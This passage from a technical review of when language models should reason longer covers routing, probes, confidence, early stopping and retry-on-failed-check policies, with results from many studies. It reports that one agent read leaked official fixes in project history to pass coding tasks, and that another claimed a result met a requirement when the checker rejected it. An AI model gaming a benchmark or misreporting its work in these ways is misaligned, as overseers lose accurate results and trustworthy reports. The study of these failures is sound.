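| PromptConf | 29.3% | 4,093 | 31.6% |
| Dynasor-CoT | 31.3% | 4,778 | 34.1% |
| Pre-Judge | 38.9% | 6,925 | 41.9% |
| ProbeConf | 47.0% | 8,190 | 46.6% |
| DEER | 47.0% | 8,269 | 46.9% |
| Entropy | 48.0% | 6,693 | 41.1% |

The last column follows from the first two rows. A program that thought about a random 44 percent of the questions would use as many tokens as PromptConf and get about 31.6 percent of all the questions right. PromptConf got 29.3 percent, and the other two prompted methods in the table also scored slightly below random choice. With 198 questions, gaps of two or three points could be luck, but nothing here suggests that asking the model helped. FlashThink kept the model reasoning on every question, so its results were identical to always thinking.

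ProbeConf and DEER kept their accuracy mainly by thinking on almost every question, so they saved only 2 to 3 percent of the tokens. Entropy did much better, scoring seven points above random choice while using a fifth fewer tokens than always thinking. But its advantage didn't carry over to MATH-500. The same model got 93 percent there with thinking and 78 percent without, and all seven methods scored within about a point of random choice.

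The internal methods also had an advantage because Tan and colleagues picked each one's cut-off by hand to get the best results. They report that the best cut-off varied unpredictably between tasks and models, and a real system would have to fix its cut-off in advance. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. With the smallest model, PromptConf beat always thinking on AIME by 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30, while using 36 percent fewer tokens.

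Choosing between thinking and answering directly could not save tokens with the largest model, because blocking its thinking made its output longer. On MATH-500, blocking left accuracy at 94 percent and raised the number of tokens from 3,462 to 3,550. On AIME, the number rose from 11,155 to 13,933. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to reason so thoroughly that it started again inside its answer.

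### Asking the model

Newer hybrid models have a setting that turns thinking on or off, or controls how much they think. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six of these models act as their own routers. Before solving a mathematics, science or programming problem, each model classified the problem's difficulty and picked a mode, using at most 256 tokens and no thinking.

Self-routing worked poorly where the choice mattered most. For gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, full thinking beat minimal thinking by 12 and 24 points. Self-routing gave up 7 and 12 of those points, and random choice with the same number of tokens would have done equally well. The two largest models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.5, did better. Their self-routing beat always thinking by 1.5 and 3.9 points with about a sixth fewer tokens. Their two modes were nearly equal on average, so a wrong choice was also less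 harmful. (In the averages for a smaller model, every method's figure is about ten points below the mean of its five scores, so the gaps between methods are safer to rely on than the levels.)

In another test, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, asked Qwen3-8B outright whether it needed to think, and this changed little. On MATH-500 it scored 85.8 percent, compared with 85.6 percent when it always thought, and used 4 percent fewer tokens. On olympiad problems it scored 69.9 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for always thinking, and saved no tokens. The model seems to have answered yes nearly every time.

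On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, accuracy under this method fell to 10.4 percent, probably because of a fault in how the answers were collected or marked. Lee and colleagues blame the model's judgment, but bad choices between modes would not lower the score that far. Qwen3-8B solved 60.4 percent of the tasks without thinking and 59.1 percent with it, so both modes must succeed on at least 19.5 percent, and a router that always picked the wrong mode would still get those right. Majority voting among direct answers, which involves no choice of mode, also scored about 10 percent.

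A system can estimate how likely the model is to succeed, and have it think when that probability is low. The estimate's usefulness depends on its calibration and sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy on average. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. It is often measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

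Models' estimates of their own chances of success are poorly calibrated. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. They switched reasoning off, since a reasoning model could have solved the task privately before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same overconfidence on command-line tasks. Estimates exceeded success rates by 13 to 38 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 15 to 41 on a harder one. The models lowered their estimates for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

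Feedback can make a model more cautious without making it much better at telling which tasks it can solve. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each of which paid $1 for solving a Python task and cost $1 for failing. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half. Even after seeing its own failures, every model still predicted success more than half the time on average. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as they went on, mainly because they declined more contracts and only slightly because they got better at choosing among them.

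If a model is 20 points too confident on every question, an engineer can correct for it by raising the confidence threshold below which the model starts thinking. No threshold can make up for low sensitivity, because the model then gives similar estimates for questions it will get right and questions it won't. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured recent models' sensitivity before they answered. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together, AUROC was 0.61 on factual questions, 0.61 on mathematics and 0.73 on logic. For five smaller open models it was between 0.56 and 0.61. Confidence measured after a quick answer usually predicted correctness better.

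A model may not be describing itself at all when it predicts its own performance. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models did things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, then asked them to predict these rates across many situations. When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 also predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did from the same record of its past behaviour (0.28 versus 0.19).

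Most of these behaviours are unrelated to thinking longer. In the closest test, models predicted how accurately a model would answer exam questions in different subjects. When models had the exact questions, their predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.43, compared with 0.83 for the average accuracy of other models on the same subjects. Models largely find the same subjects hard, so other models' results are a better guide than a model's prediction.

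### Reading the network

A model may hold information about a question that it doesn't express when someone asks. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer produces. Building one takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many questions and save the activations from one layer at the end of each question, before the model writes anything.
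2. Let the model answer, and record what happened, such as whether it was right or how many tokens it wrote.
3. Find one weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum predicts the recorded outcome as well as possible.
4. Test the weights on new questions.

As an invented example, suppose a list has two numbers, 0.5 and −1.0, and the probe has weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of 0.3. The sum is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1.0) + 0.3 = 0.3, which a standard formula converts to a 57 percent chance of success. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the sum still takes almost no time, and the probe doesn't change the model's own weights.

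Probes are good at predicting how long a model will think. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found correlations above 0.8 between predicted and actual reasoning length on competition mathematics. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, trained probes on 497 olympiad problems to predict how many tokens one reference model, Qwen3.5-4B, would write. Probes reading the activations of four different models ranked the problems in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.79 (1 would be the exact order).

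Such a probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model might not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and observing the effect, a technique called steering. Sheng and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations for hard and easy questions. Subtracting part of this difference from the models' activations made them reason for less time and usually get more questions wrong, while adding it made them reason for longer. Ishraq and colleagues pushed Qwen3.5-4B's activations along their own probe's direction, which changed the probe's reading but not the length of the reasoning. They tried only one layer and one strength on 60 problems, so a stronger push might have worked. Sheng and colleagues' result is better evidence that models use some early signal to set the length of their reasoning.

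Probes can also predict whether a model will answer correctly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on several models and compared them with two measures that use only the question's text. These were the number of words and TF-IDF, which scores each word by how often it occurs in a question and how rare it is elsewhere. The table gives AUROC on mathematics for gpt-oss-20B, which counted as right on a question if the most common of its five answers was correct.

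| Effort level | Accuracy | Probe | Words in the question (TF-IDF) | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

All three signals predict success less well as the model thinks more. At high effort, the model fails on only 8 percent of the problems, and those failures are harder to recognise from the question. A small neural network used as a probe made up most of the drop in prediction at high effort, reaching 0.76, but it was much worse than the simple probe at predicting how often the model would succeed over several attempts.

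Stated confidence usually omits some of this information. In the five open models Kale tested, probes on the question alone beat stated confidence by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Kale also trained a second kind of probe to predict, from the question, the output of a probe on the finished answer. This recovered much of the improvement in calibration that comes from waiting for an answer.

### What the wording gives away

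The TF-IDF column shows that the words of a question alone partly predict failure, since some topics and phrasings tend to go with it. On programming problems, word features sometimes predicted as well as the probe. For one DeepSeek model, Lugoloobi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 for word features and 0.81 for the probe. Ishraq and colleagues estimate that surface features explain about half of the variation in their length probe's readings.

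*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how easily a probe can seem better than it is. The study gave logic puzzles to a looped model, which runs its layers several times for each token, and used a probe to read the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before it had stated an answer. On the first set of puzzles, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens.

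Kirin then ran 1,164 new puzzles and added simple facts about each question to the comparison, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The simple facts and token probabilities together scored 0.681, and the hidden states scored 0.683. Combining all three gave 0.734, but the gain could be chance. The comparison slightly favours the simple facts because they include which answer option was correct, which nobody knows for a new question.

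The hidden states also contained information besides the puzzle's difficulty. When the model had answered the same puzzle once correctly and once incorrectly, the probe gave the correct attempt the higher score in 74 percent of 73 pairs. No signal taken from the question alone could do this, because the question is the same for both attempts. When a model answers a question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, mode selection can at best estimate the odds of a correct answer.

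### Difficulty, chance of success, or gain?

A mode selector needs to predict how much thinking will improve the answer, and most of these signals track something else. Probes that predict reasoning length mostly track how hard a problem is for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues used contest problems with difficulty ratings calculated from students' results. Their probes predicted these ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. As its effort level rose, gpt-oss-20B increasingly wrote long chains of thought for problems that students find hard, even those it solved reliably. A system that used predicted length to decide when to think would also tend to choose thinking for these problems.

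Asking a model to grade a question also gives an estimate of its difficulty, but thinking doesn't always help with harder questions. On one set of programming problems, Ning and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 35.9 percent without thinking and 21.6 percent with it. When the model chose for itself whether to think, it solved 29.9 percent and used nearly as many tokens as when it always thought.

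Stated confidence and success probes track the chance of success in one mode, so a low score doesn't show whether thinking would help or the model would fail anyway. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a different paper from Gong and colleagues' similarly titled one, reports that the length of a model's reasoning mattered mainly on questions it solved some of the time, and barely changed accuracy on the easiest and hardest ones. Thinking is therefore most useful on questions of intermediate difficulty, where a success score is least decisive.

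Two success estimates can be turned into a gain by subtracting one from the other. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and effort level, then picked the option with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much accuracy a unit of cost is worth. Suppose the quick option has a 70 percent chance at a cost of 0.1 and the slow one an 85 percent chance at a cost of 0.9. With λ = 0.1, they score 0.69 and 0.76, so the router thinks. With λ = 0.3, they score 0.67 and 0.58, and it doesn't. On the MATH benchmark, this router matched the best single option's 92 percent at 70 percent lower cost. Some of its savings need no knowledge of the question, though. On GSM8K, a small mathematics model scored 94.5 percent for $0.34, and gpt-oss-20B at high effort scored 94.4 percent for $2.40, so the best policy was to send everything to the small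 model.

Other engineers train a router on how much thinking improves the answer. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes one by Guo and colleagues that is trained on questions run in both modes. It predicts the gain from thinking, net of the tokens used, and turns on thinking only when the prediction passes a threshold. *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) presents GainRouter, a classifier trained to choose thinking for questions that only the slow mode solved and a direct answer for those the fast mode solved. Its training leaves out questions that both modes failed, so it isn't trained to skip thinking when thinking won't help.

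The gain from extra computation can be defined in more than one way. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) measures it on a task in African languages, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Extra computation corrected 24.7 percent of the answers, turned 11.2 percent from right to wrong, and left 64.1 percent as right or wrong as before. Using it on every question would therefore raise accuracy by 13.5 points, while a perfect selector would raise accuracy by 24.7 points and use it on only about a quarter of the questions. Gain can also be defined as the rise in the probability the model gives to the right answer, but this had a correlation of only 0.655 with whether extra computation corrected the answer or made it wrong. A router trained on that measure could use extra computation to make the model more confident in answers it already had right.

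## Is it better to answer first and then decide whether to think?

A system can answer a question directly and then decide whether to think, whereas a router that sees only the question has to predict how good a direct answer would be. Answering first usually adds little time. In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) timed a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on one graphics processor. The model took about 0.15 seconds to read a question and answer it directly, and a median of 30 seconds to think.

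A system can also decide later, partway through a chain of thought or after something outside the model has checked the answer.

### Thinking only when confidence is low

Here too, the system usually applies a confidence threshold after a quick answer, based on the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. If confidence is too low, the model thinks, or the system passes the question to a stronger model (deferral).

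As in mode selection, such a rule needs sensitivity more than calibration. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The first gives 60 percent confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The second gives 95 percent to its 60 right answers and 85 percent to its 40 wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, yet a threshold of 90 percent sends all 40 wrong answers and none of the right ones on for more thought. The first model has an AUROC of 0.5 and the second an AUROC of 1.

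*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), a single-author study run on home computers, found this pattern in the video game Doom. Small decision models chose commands, such as attacking, collecting an item or opening a door, from a list in one forward pass, without writing any text. Accuracy was measured as agreement with a rule-based program on 600 test questions. Bailo then had a larger reasoning model, Qwen3.6, answer the 30 percent of questions on which the small model was least confident, and compared this with handing over a random 30 percent. Qwen3.6 alone agreed with the program on 69 percent of the questions.

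| Small model | Accuracy alone | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy after deferring 30% | Gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.16 | 0.89 | 75% | +15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.29 | 0.77 | 67% | +5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.28 | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.21 | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |

The least accurate of these four models worked best in the pairing because its confidence was the most informative. Deferring only its mistakes would have reached 76 percent. Calibration was a poor guide to how informative a model's confidence was, since two of the best-calibrated models in the study had middling AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70. Bailo tested nine small models, each with the options in a fixed order and in a shuffled one. Across the 18 results, the rank correlation between AUROC and the gain over random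 deferral was 0.87, although the results are not independent.

The 15-point gain is overstated because Bailo chose the best model and the deferral rate on the same questions used to measure it. When Bailo chose them on half of the games and measured the gain on the other half, the gain was 13 points, or 8 with shuffled options. The combination was also not reliably better than asking the reasoning model every time, but it dependably reached roughly the same accuracy with a fraction of the work.

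These figures apply when the reasoning model has all the time it needs, which it doesn't in a live game. Bailo therefore ran 33 three-minute games in which the small model made a decision every half second while the game kept going. In most versions, a reasoning model stepped in when the small model was unsure or the player seemed stuck. No version finished the level.

By the time a plan took effect, the information it was based on was often 9 to 29 seconds old. Bailo had also told the reasoning model that some doors need keys, but the description of the game did not include whether a particular door was locked. Of 25 plans that failed at closed doors, 17 led the model to conclude that it needed a key. It could have checked this only by trying the door, not by thinking longer.

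When a fixed instruction to explore replaced the reasoning model, the player still covered an average of 83 squares of the map per game. It died 2.7 times per game with the fixed instruction and 1.3 times with the reasoning model, but this difference could be chance because each version was tested in only three games.

### Errors that thinking doesn't fix

Even a sensitive signal predicts only errors, not which of them thinking would correct. Ding and colleagues measured how much this matters.

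The researchers used questions with 2 to 16 fixed options, including exam questions, messages to sort by topic, date arithmetic and chess puzzles. Their system lists the options under letters and reads the probability the model gives to each letter. If the model's confidence is below a threshold, the model writes a chain of thought of up to 4,096 tokens, and the system reads the probabilities again. The researchers chose the threshold on 5,582 labelled questions so that accuracy stayed within one point of always thinking, then tested it on 8,359 others. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B.

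| Policy | Accuracy | Thinking tokens, compared with always thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Never think | 62.2% | 0% |
| Think when unsure | 81.6% | 81% |
| Think when unsure, stop once confident | 81.6% | 72% |
| Always think | 82.7% | 100% |

The savings fell short of the researchers' target. They decided before the experiment to aim for accuracy within 1.5 points of always thinking, while using thinking on at most half of the questions. All four models met the accuracy goal, but used thinking on about 61 to 75 percent of the questions.

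Low confidence can indicate that a model's direct answer is likely to be wrong, but not whether thinking will be worthwhile. Qwen3.5-27B's direct answers to chess puzzles were right only 40.4 percent of the time. Its confidence was low, so the system had it think about 97.8 percent of the puzzles, but its accuracy rose only to 45.8 percent. Its confidence was also low on date comparisons, where the system had it think about 99.7 percent of the questions and accuracy rose from 35.5 to 99 percent.

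Over the whole test, thinking corrected 1,971 answers and turned 260 right answers wrong. A perfect selector would have used thinking on only those 1,971 questions, 24 percent of the total, and reached 85.8 percent accuracy.

Asking the model whether it could answer a question at a glance worked better than confidence for choosing when to think. For Qwen3.5-27B, the reply was a worse predictor of whether the direct answer was right (an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.80), but it was better at identifying questions where thinking would correct the answer. Ranking questions by this reply captured 49 percent of a perfect selector's advantage over random choice, compared with 44 percent for confidence. The reply also beat confidence on two other models and tied on the fourth.

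Models did worse than this when Tan, Ning, Lee and their colleagues asked them to judge questions in advance. Ding and colleagues may have got a better result because they used the reply as a score for ranking questions, rather than acting on the model's choice. Their test also mixed routine questions with generated multi-step puzzles, which may be easy to tell apart.

Confidence is still useful for deciding which direct answers to accept. Ding and colleagues used a statistical test to pick a confidence threshold that should keep the error rate of accepted answers below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5 percent, Qwen3.5-27B answered 24.5 percent of the questions directly, and 3.9 percent of those answers were wrong. The 9-billion-parameter version couldn't meet the limit on any set of answers, so it had to think about every question. The method assumes that new questions resemble the labelled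 ones used to set the threshold.

The policy that stops once confident saves more because it doesn't always generate a full chain. The system checks the letters after 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. It answered 35.5 percent of questions directly, stopped early on 25.5 percent and used the whole chain on 39 percent.

Accuracy was 62.7 percent after 256 tokens of thinking, hardly better than answering directly, but rose to 77.4 percent after 1,024 tokens and 81.4 percent after 2,048. A system that tried a little thinking and gave up when nothing improved would have stopped too soon. The model's uncorrected confidence also grew faster than its accuracy as the chain got longer, so the researchers had to correct it separately at each checkpoint.

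### Stopping partway through a chain

Ding and colleagues' policy is a form of early exit. Most early-exit methods work in the same way:

1. The system pauses the chain at a checkpoint, such as the end of a paragraph.
2. It measures some sign that the model is ready to answer.
3. If the sign is strong enough, the system inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model answers from what it has written so far.
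4. Otherwise the chain continues from the same point.

The methods differ mainly in the sign they use to decide when to stop thinking. One sign is a trial answer. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, a 2026 study, the system gives the model the question and the first part of its reasoning, ends the reasoning there and asks for the answer. A method called Answer Convergence stops when consecutive trial answers agree. If a model working on 17 × 24 gives 398, 408, 408 and 408 at four checkpoints, the repeated 408s suggest that it has finished.

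Another sign is entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probability is. If the model gives two answers 50 percent each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives them 97 and 3 percent, the entropy is 0.19 bits. The EAT method inserts the end marker, measures the entropy of what would come next, and stops once the entropy has settled. Other methods use a probe, which needs training but no trial answer.

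*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on five models and eight tests. One full chain was recorded for each question and every method was run on it, so differences between chains did not affect the comparison. The table gives average accuracy for gpt-oss-20b. DEER relies on the probability of a trial answer, and EntroCut on entropy. The last row counts a question as solved if the model got it right at any of 12 chain lengths.

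| Policy | Mathematics and science | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never think | 38.1% | 38.5% | 53.6% |
| Answer Convergence | 74.1% | not tested | 60.9% |
| EntroCut | 77.3% | 47.8% | 59.5% |
| DEER | 77.3% | 52.8% | 59.4% |
| Full chain | 82.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Best length in hindsight | 89.4% | 62.4% | 70.3% |

No method was best across models and subjects. Methods that saved many tokens usually lost accuracy compared with the full chain. Most failures came from stopping too early. On factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.5 percent with DEER and 52.4 percent with no thinking, even though DEER used more tokens.

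The hindsight row makes early exit look more promising than it is. A model that gets 12 chances at a yes-or-no question will often get it right at least once by luck, and no stopping rule could identify which attempt to keep. The room for improvement is therefore smaller than the gap in the table, though the study doesn't show by how much.

Trial answers also add computation. A trial answer in mathematics may be a single number, but in programming it can run to thousands of tokens, and the first 20 are usually standard opening lines that don't indicate whether the program will work. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues left methods that compare complete answers out of their main programming test.

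Stopping late has a risk too, because a model can abandon a right answer. The researchers took cases where one method stopped at a right answer and checked how often methods that stopped later in the same chain gave a wrong one. For gpt-oss-20b, this happened less than 4 percent of the time on three mathematics tests, but 13 percent of the time on graduate-level science questions. Some of these changes are random variation in the model's answers, so the researchers also stopped chains at random points and generated eight answers at each. The average drop in accuracy from an earlier stop to a later one was 1.2 percentage points larger than chance would produce. So thinking longer does make these models lose some right answers, but the effect is small on average.

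A model may not have finished reasoning even when its answers agree. In a small sample of reasoning chains that kept switching between right and wrong, the model's written conclusion stayed the same in about 40 percent of the switches. Forcing the model to stop early can also fail. Qwen3.5-4B often kept reasoning inside its answer after early stops, using words such as "wait" or "hmm" in nearly half of cases.

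### Following difficulty as it changes

The work remaining should shrink as a chain of thought progresses, but it may not if the chain has taken a wrong turn. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) use this in *DyCon* to adjust how much a model reconsiders its work. They ran each model on 600 competition mathematics problems and, at every paragraph break, saved its activations and the number of tokens left in the chain. They then trained a probe to predict the remaining length from the activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treated its prediction as the current difficulty.

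When the model works on a new question, DyCon updates this estimate at each paragraph break and lowers the scores of words such as "wait", with larger reductions for easier questions. Suppose the score for "wait" is 9 above the average for all words. If the estimated difficulty is 0.1, DyCon subtracts (1 − 0.1) × 9 = 8.1, which divides the odds of that word by about 3,300. When the difficulty is above a set threshold, DyCon uses the square root of this gap. At 0.8, it subtracts only (1 − 0.8) × √9 = 0.6, which divides the odds by 1.8. DyCon never forces the model to stop, so an error in the estimate does less damage than a badly timed exit.

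With Qwen3-14B, DyCon kept the full chain's 95 percent accuracy on MATH-500 and used 27 percent fewer tokens. DEER used 33 percent fewer but lost one percentage point of accuracy. On AIME 2024, both kept the full chain's accuracy, and DEER used 40 percent fewer tokens, compared with 17 percent for DyCon. DyCon is therefore more cautious, but not better on every test.

The changing estimate seems to matter. When Tu and colleagues replaced it with a fixed reduction, another model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 16 problems (53.3 percent) to 10 (33.3 percent). A version that used entropy instead matched DyCon on this test, but it saved only 3 percent of the tokens on school word problems, compared with DyCon's 28 percent.

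However, remaining length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A model that habitually checks its work five times will keep writing long after it has found the answer. DyCon predicts how long the model would normally continue, but not how much continuing would help.

In *Learning When to Think*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate usefulness directly, for the narrower task of finding documents. Their system, AURA, reasons about a search query one sentence at a time. After each sentence, it turns the query and the reasoning so far into a list of numbers to compare with similar lists for the documents. A small network estimates how well the current list separates relevant documents from misleading ones. AURA stops reasoning when the estimate no longer rises, and searches with the best list so far.

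| Rule for choosing when to stop | Search quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random point in the chain | 32.3 |
| Stop according to entropy | 32.8 |
| Full chain | 33.0 |
| AURA | 34.7 |
| Best point, chosen with the relevant documents known | 35.0 |

AURA wrote 96 tokens per query and took 0.76 seconds, compared with 332 tokens and 4.6 seconds for the full chain. Its results were also better, because later sentences in a chain can be true and still make a search worse. For a query about insects and LED lights, the early reasoning contained the distinction that identified the right documents. Later sentences added background about evolution and insect ecology, which moved the query closer to documents on those subjects.

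AURA's stopping rule came much closer to the ideal than any of the general methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested, probably mainly because every intermediate step could be scored. AURA's training data listed the relevant documents for each query, so the researchers could calculate how much each sentence helped. A half-finished mathematical proof has no comparable score. Entropy was little better than a random choice even on AURA's own task.

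### Trying again after a failed check

A system can also make a low-effort attempt, have something outside the model check it, and think harder only if the answer fails the check. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared this policy with fixed effort levels in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. They tested three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model had three to five effort settings, and for most models one of these turned reasoning off.

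In two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 (mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (science), a model answers each question in one response. In the other two, it works as an agent. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in which the agent types commands into a computer and reads the results. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent has to fix real software projects, and the researchers used 44 of its tasks.

Higher effort usually raised the total number of tasks solved, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on the science questions, it gained 21 and lost five, for a net gain of 16. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at the highest level tested, gaining five and losing eight.

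The losses on agent tasks are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers ran each task only once per effort level. If a model has a 70 percent chance of solving a task at either level, it will solve the task at low effort and fail it at high effort 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent of the time, even though effort makes no difference. The researchers accept this and do not claim that higher effort made any particular task harder.

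To check the pattern, the researchers examined published results from DeepSWE, another set of 113 programming tasks, on which each model had four attempts per effort level. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four times at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 when it went from high to extra-high effort. But the researchers found that losses occurred at rates comparable to chance. For example, a task with a 30 percent chance of success at both levels would count as lost 18 percent of the time. Someone who runs a task once at high effort therefore can't count on solving everything that low effort would have solved.

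The evidence on cost is stronger. Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so extra effort could not have improved the result. The highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On these tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Some of the increase came from longer reasoning, but the agent also took about twice as many turns and had to process the growing record of its work on each turn.

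Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 turns with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. Thinking a little first can be cheaper than having to retry after acting without thinking.

Effort also changed what the agents did. The original SWE-Bench Pro files included each project's history, which sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at the highest, and its success rate rose from 61.4 to 77.3 percent. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the success rate was 59.1 percent at both effort levels. The comparison is rough because it covers 44 tasks, but much of the apparent benefit of thinking longer may have come from finding the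 official fix.

### Choosing the effort and climbing the ladder

Sun and colleagues first prompted each model to read the task description and choose the lowest effort level that it predicted would solve the task. This self-routing was not consistently better than choosing levels at random, so it did little to improve on the earlier results for mode selection.

For comparison, the researchers calculated the results of an oracle that uses the cheapest level that succeeded on each task. The oracle did much better than self-routing, but it knows the outcomes in advance. On the agent tasks it also benefits from luck, because each level was run only once and the oracle can pick any level that happened to succeed.

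The retry policy, which the researchers call naïve laddering, starts at the lowest reasoning level. If the attempt fails an outside check, the model starts from scratch at the highest level. The researchers reconstructed this policy from the recorded attempts rather than running it live, and they included the cost of both attempts for each retry.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench | Success at highest effort | Success with retry policy | Change in cost |
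|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

Across the eight models, the median saving was 25 percent on AIME, 42 percent on the science questions and 16 percent on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, the policy saved money for four models and cost more for the other four, including 88 percent more for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

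In this reconstruction, the policy could not have solved fewer tasks than the highest effort alone, because it keeps every low-effort success and uses the recorded high-effort attempt for everything else. It also gets two attempts at some tasks, while a fixed effort level gets one. The researchers used the DeepSWE results to separate the benefit of a second attempt from the benefit of more effort.

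| Model, on DeepSWE | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. Raising the effort for the second attempt helped much more than repeating the low-effort one. Two attempts at the highest level solved the most tasks, but cost about 60 percent more than starting at low effort.

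Whether starting with low effort saves money depends on how often the low-effort attempt succeeds. If a low-effort attempt costs $1 and a high-effort one costs $3, starting low costs an average of $1 + $3 × (chance of failure), which is less than $3 if the low-effort attempt succeeds more than a third of the time. In general, its success rate has to exceed the low-effort cost divided by the high-effort cost. This assumes that tasks needing a retry cost no more than average, and they may well cost more.

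Sun and colleagues also counted waiting time, valuing a user's time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. On Terminal-Bench, starting low then cut the total cost of using GPT-5.6 Terra by 19.5 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for the bill alone. The calculation assumes that the user does nothing else while the model works, so it probably overstates the benefit for people who leave an agent running in the background.

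### What each decision needs

| When the system decides | What it needs | Where this is easiest to get |
|---|---|---|
| After a quick answer | Confidence that predicts whether thinking will fix the answer | Questions with a few fixed options and many labelled examples |
| During thinking | A stopping rule that recognises when more thinking won't help | Tasks with short answers or measurable progress |
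| After an outside check | A reliable checker and time for another attempt | Programs with tests, or results that are easy to verify |

A reliable checker gives the clearest information about when to think longer. By Ding and colleagues' figures, if every direct answer from Qwen3.5-27B had been checked, the system would have had the model think only about the 38 percent that were wrong and would have reached 85.8 percent accuracy. When the system used confidence to decide, it had the model think about 62 percent of the questions and reached 81.6 percent accuracy.

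But most of those questions have no such checker in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues could check answers to AIME and the science questions only because they had the answer key, and a user with the key would not need the model. Software is a more realistic case because programmers often write tests, though tests can miss mistakes.

A model's own checking is not dependable. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the official checker rejected it. The low-effort attempt passed. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more at high effort, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed.

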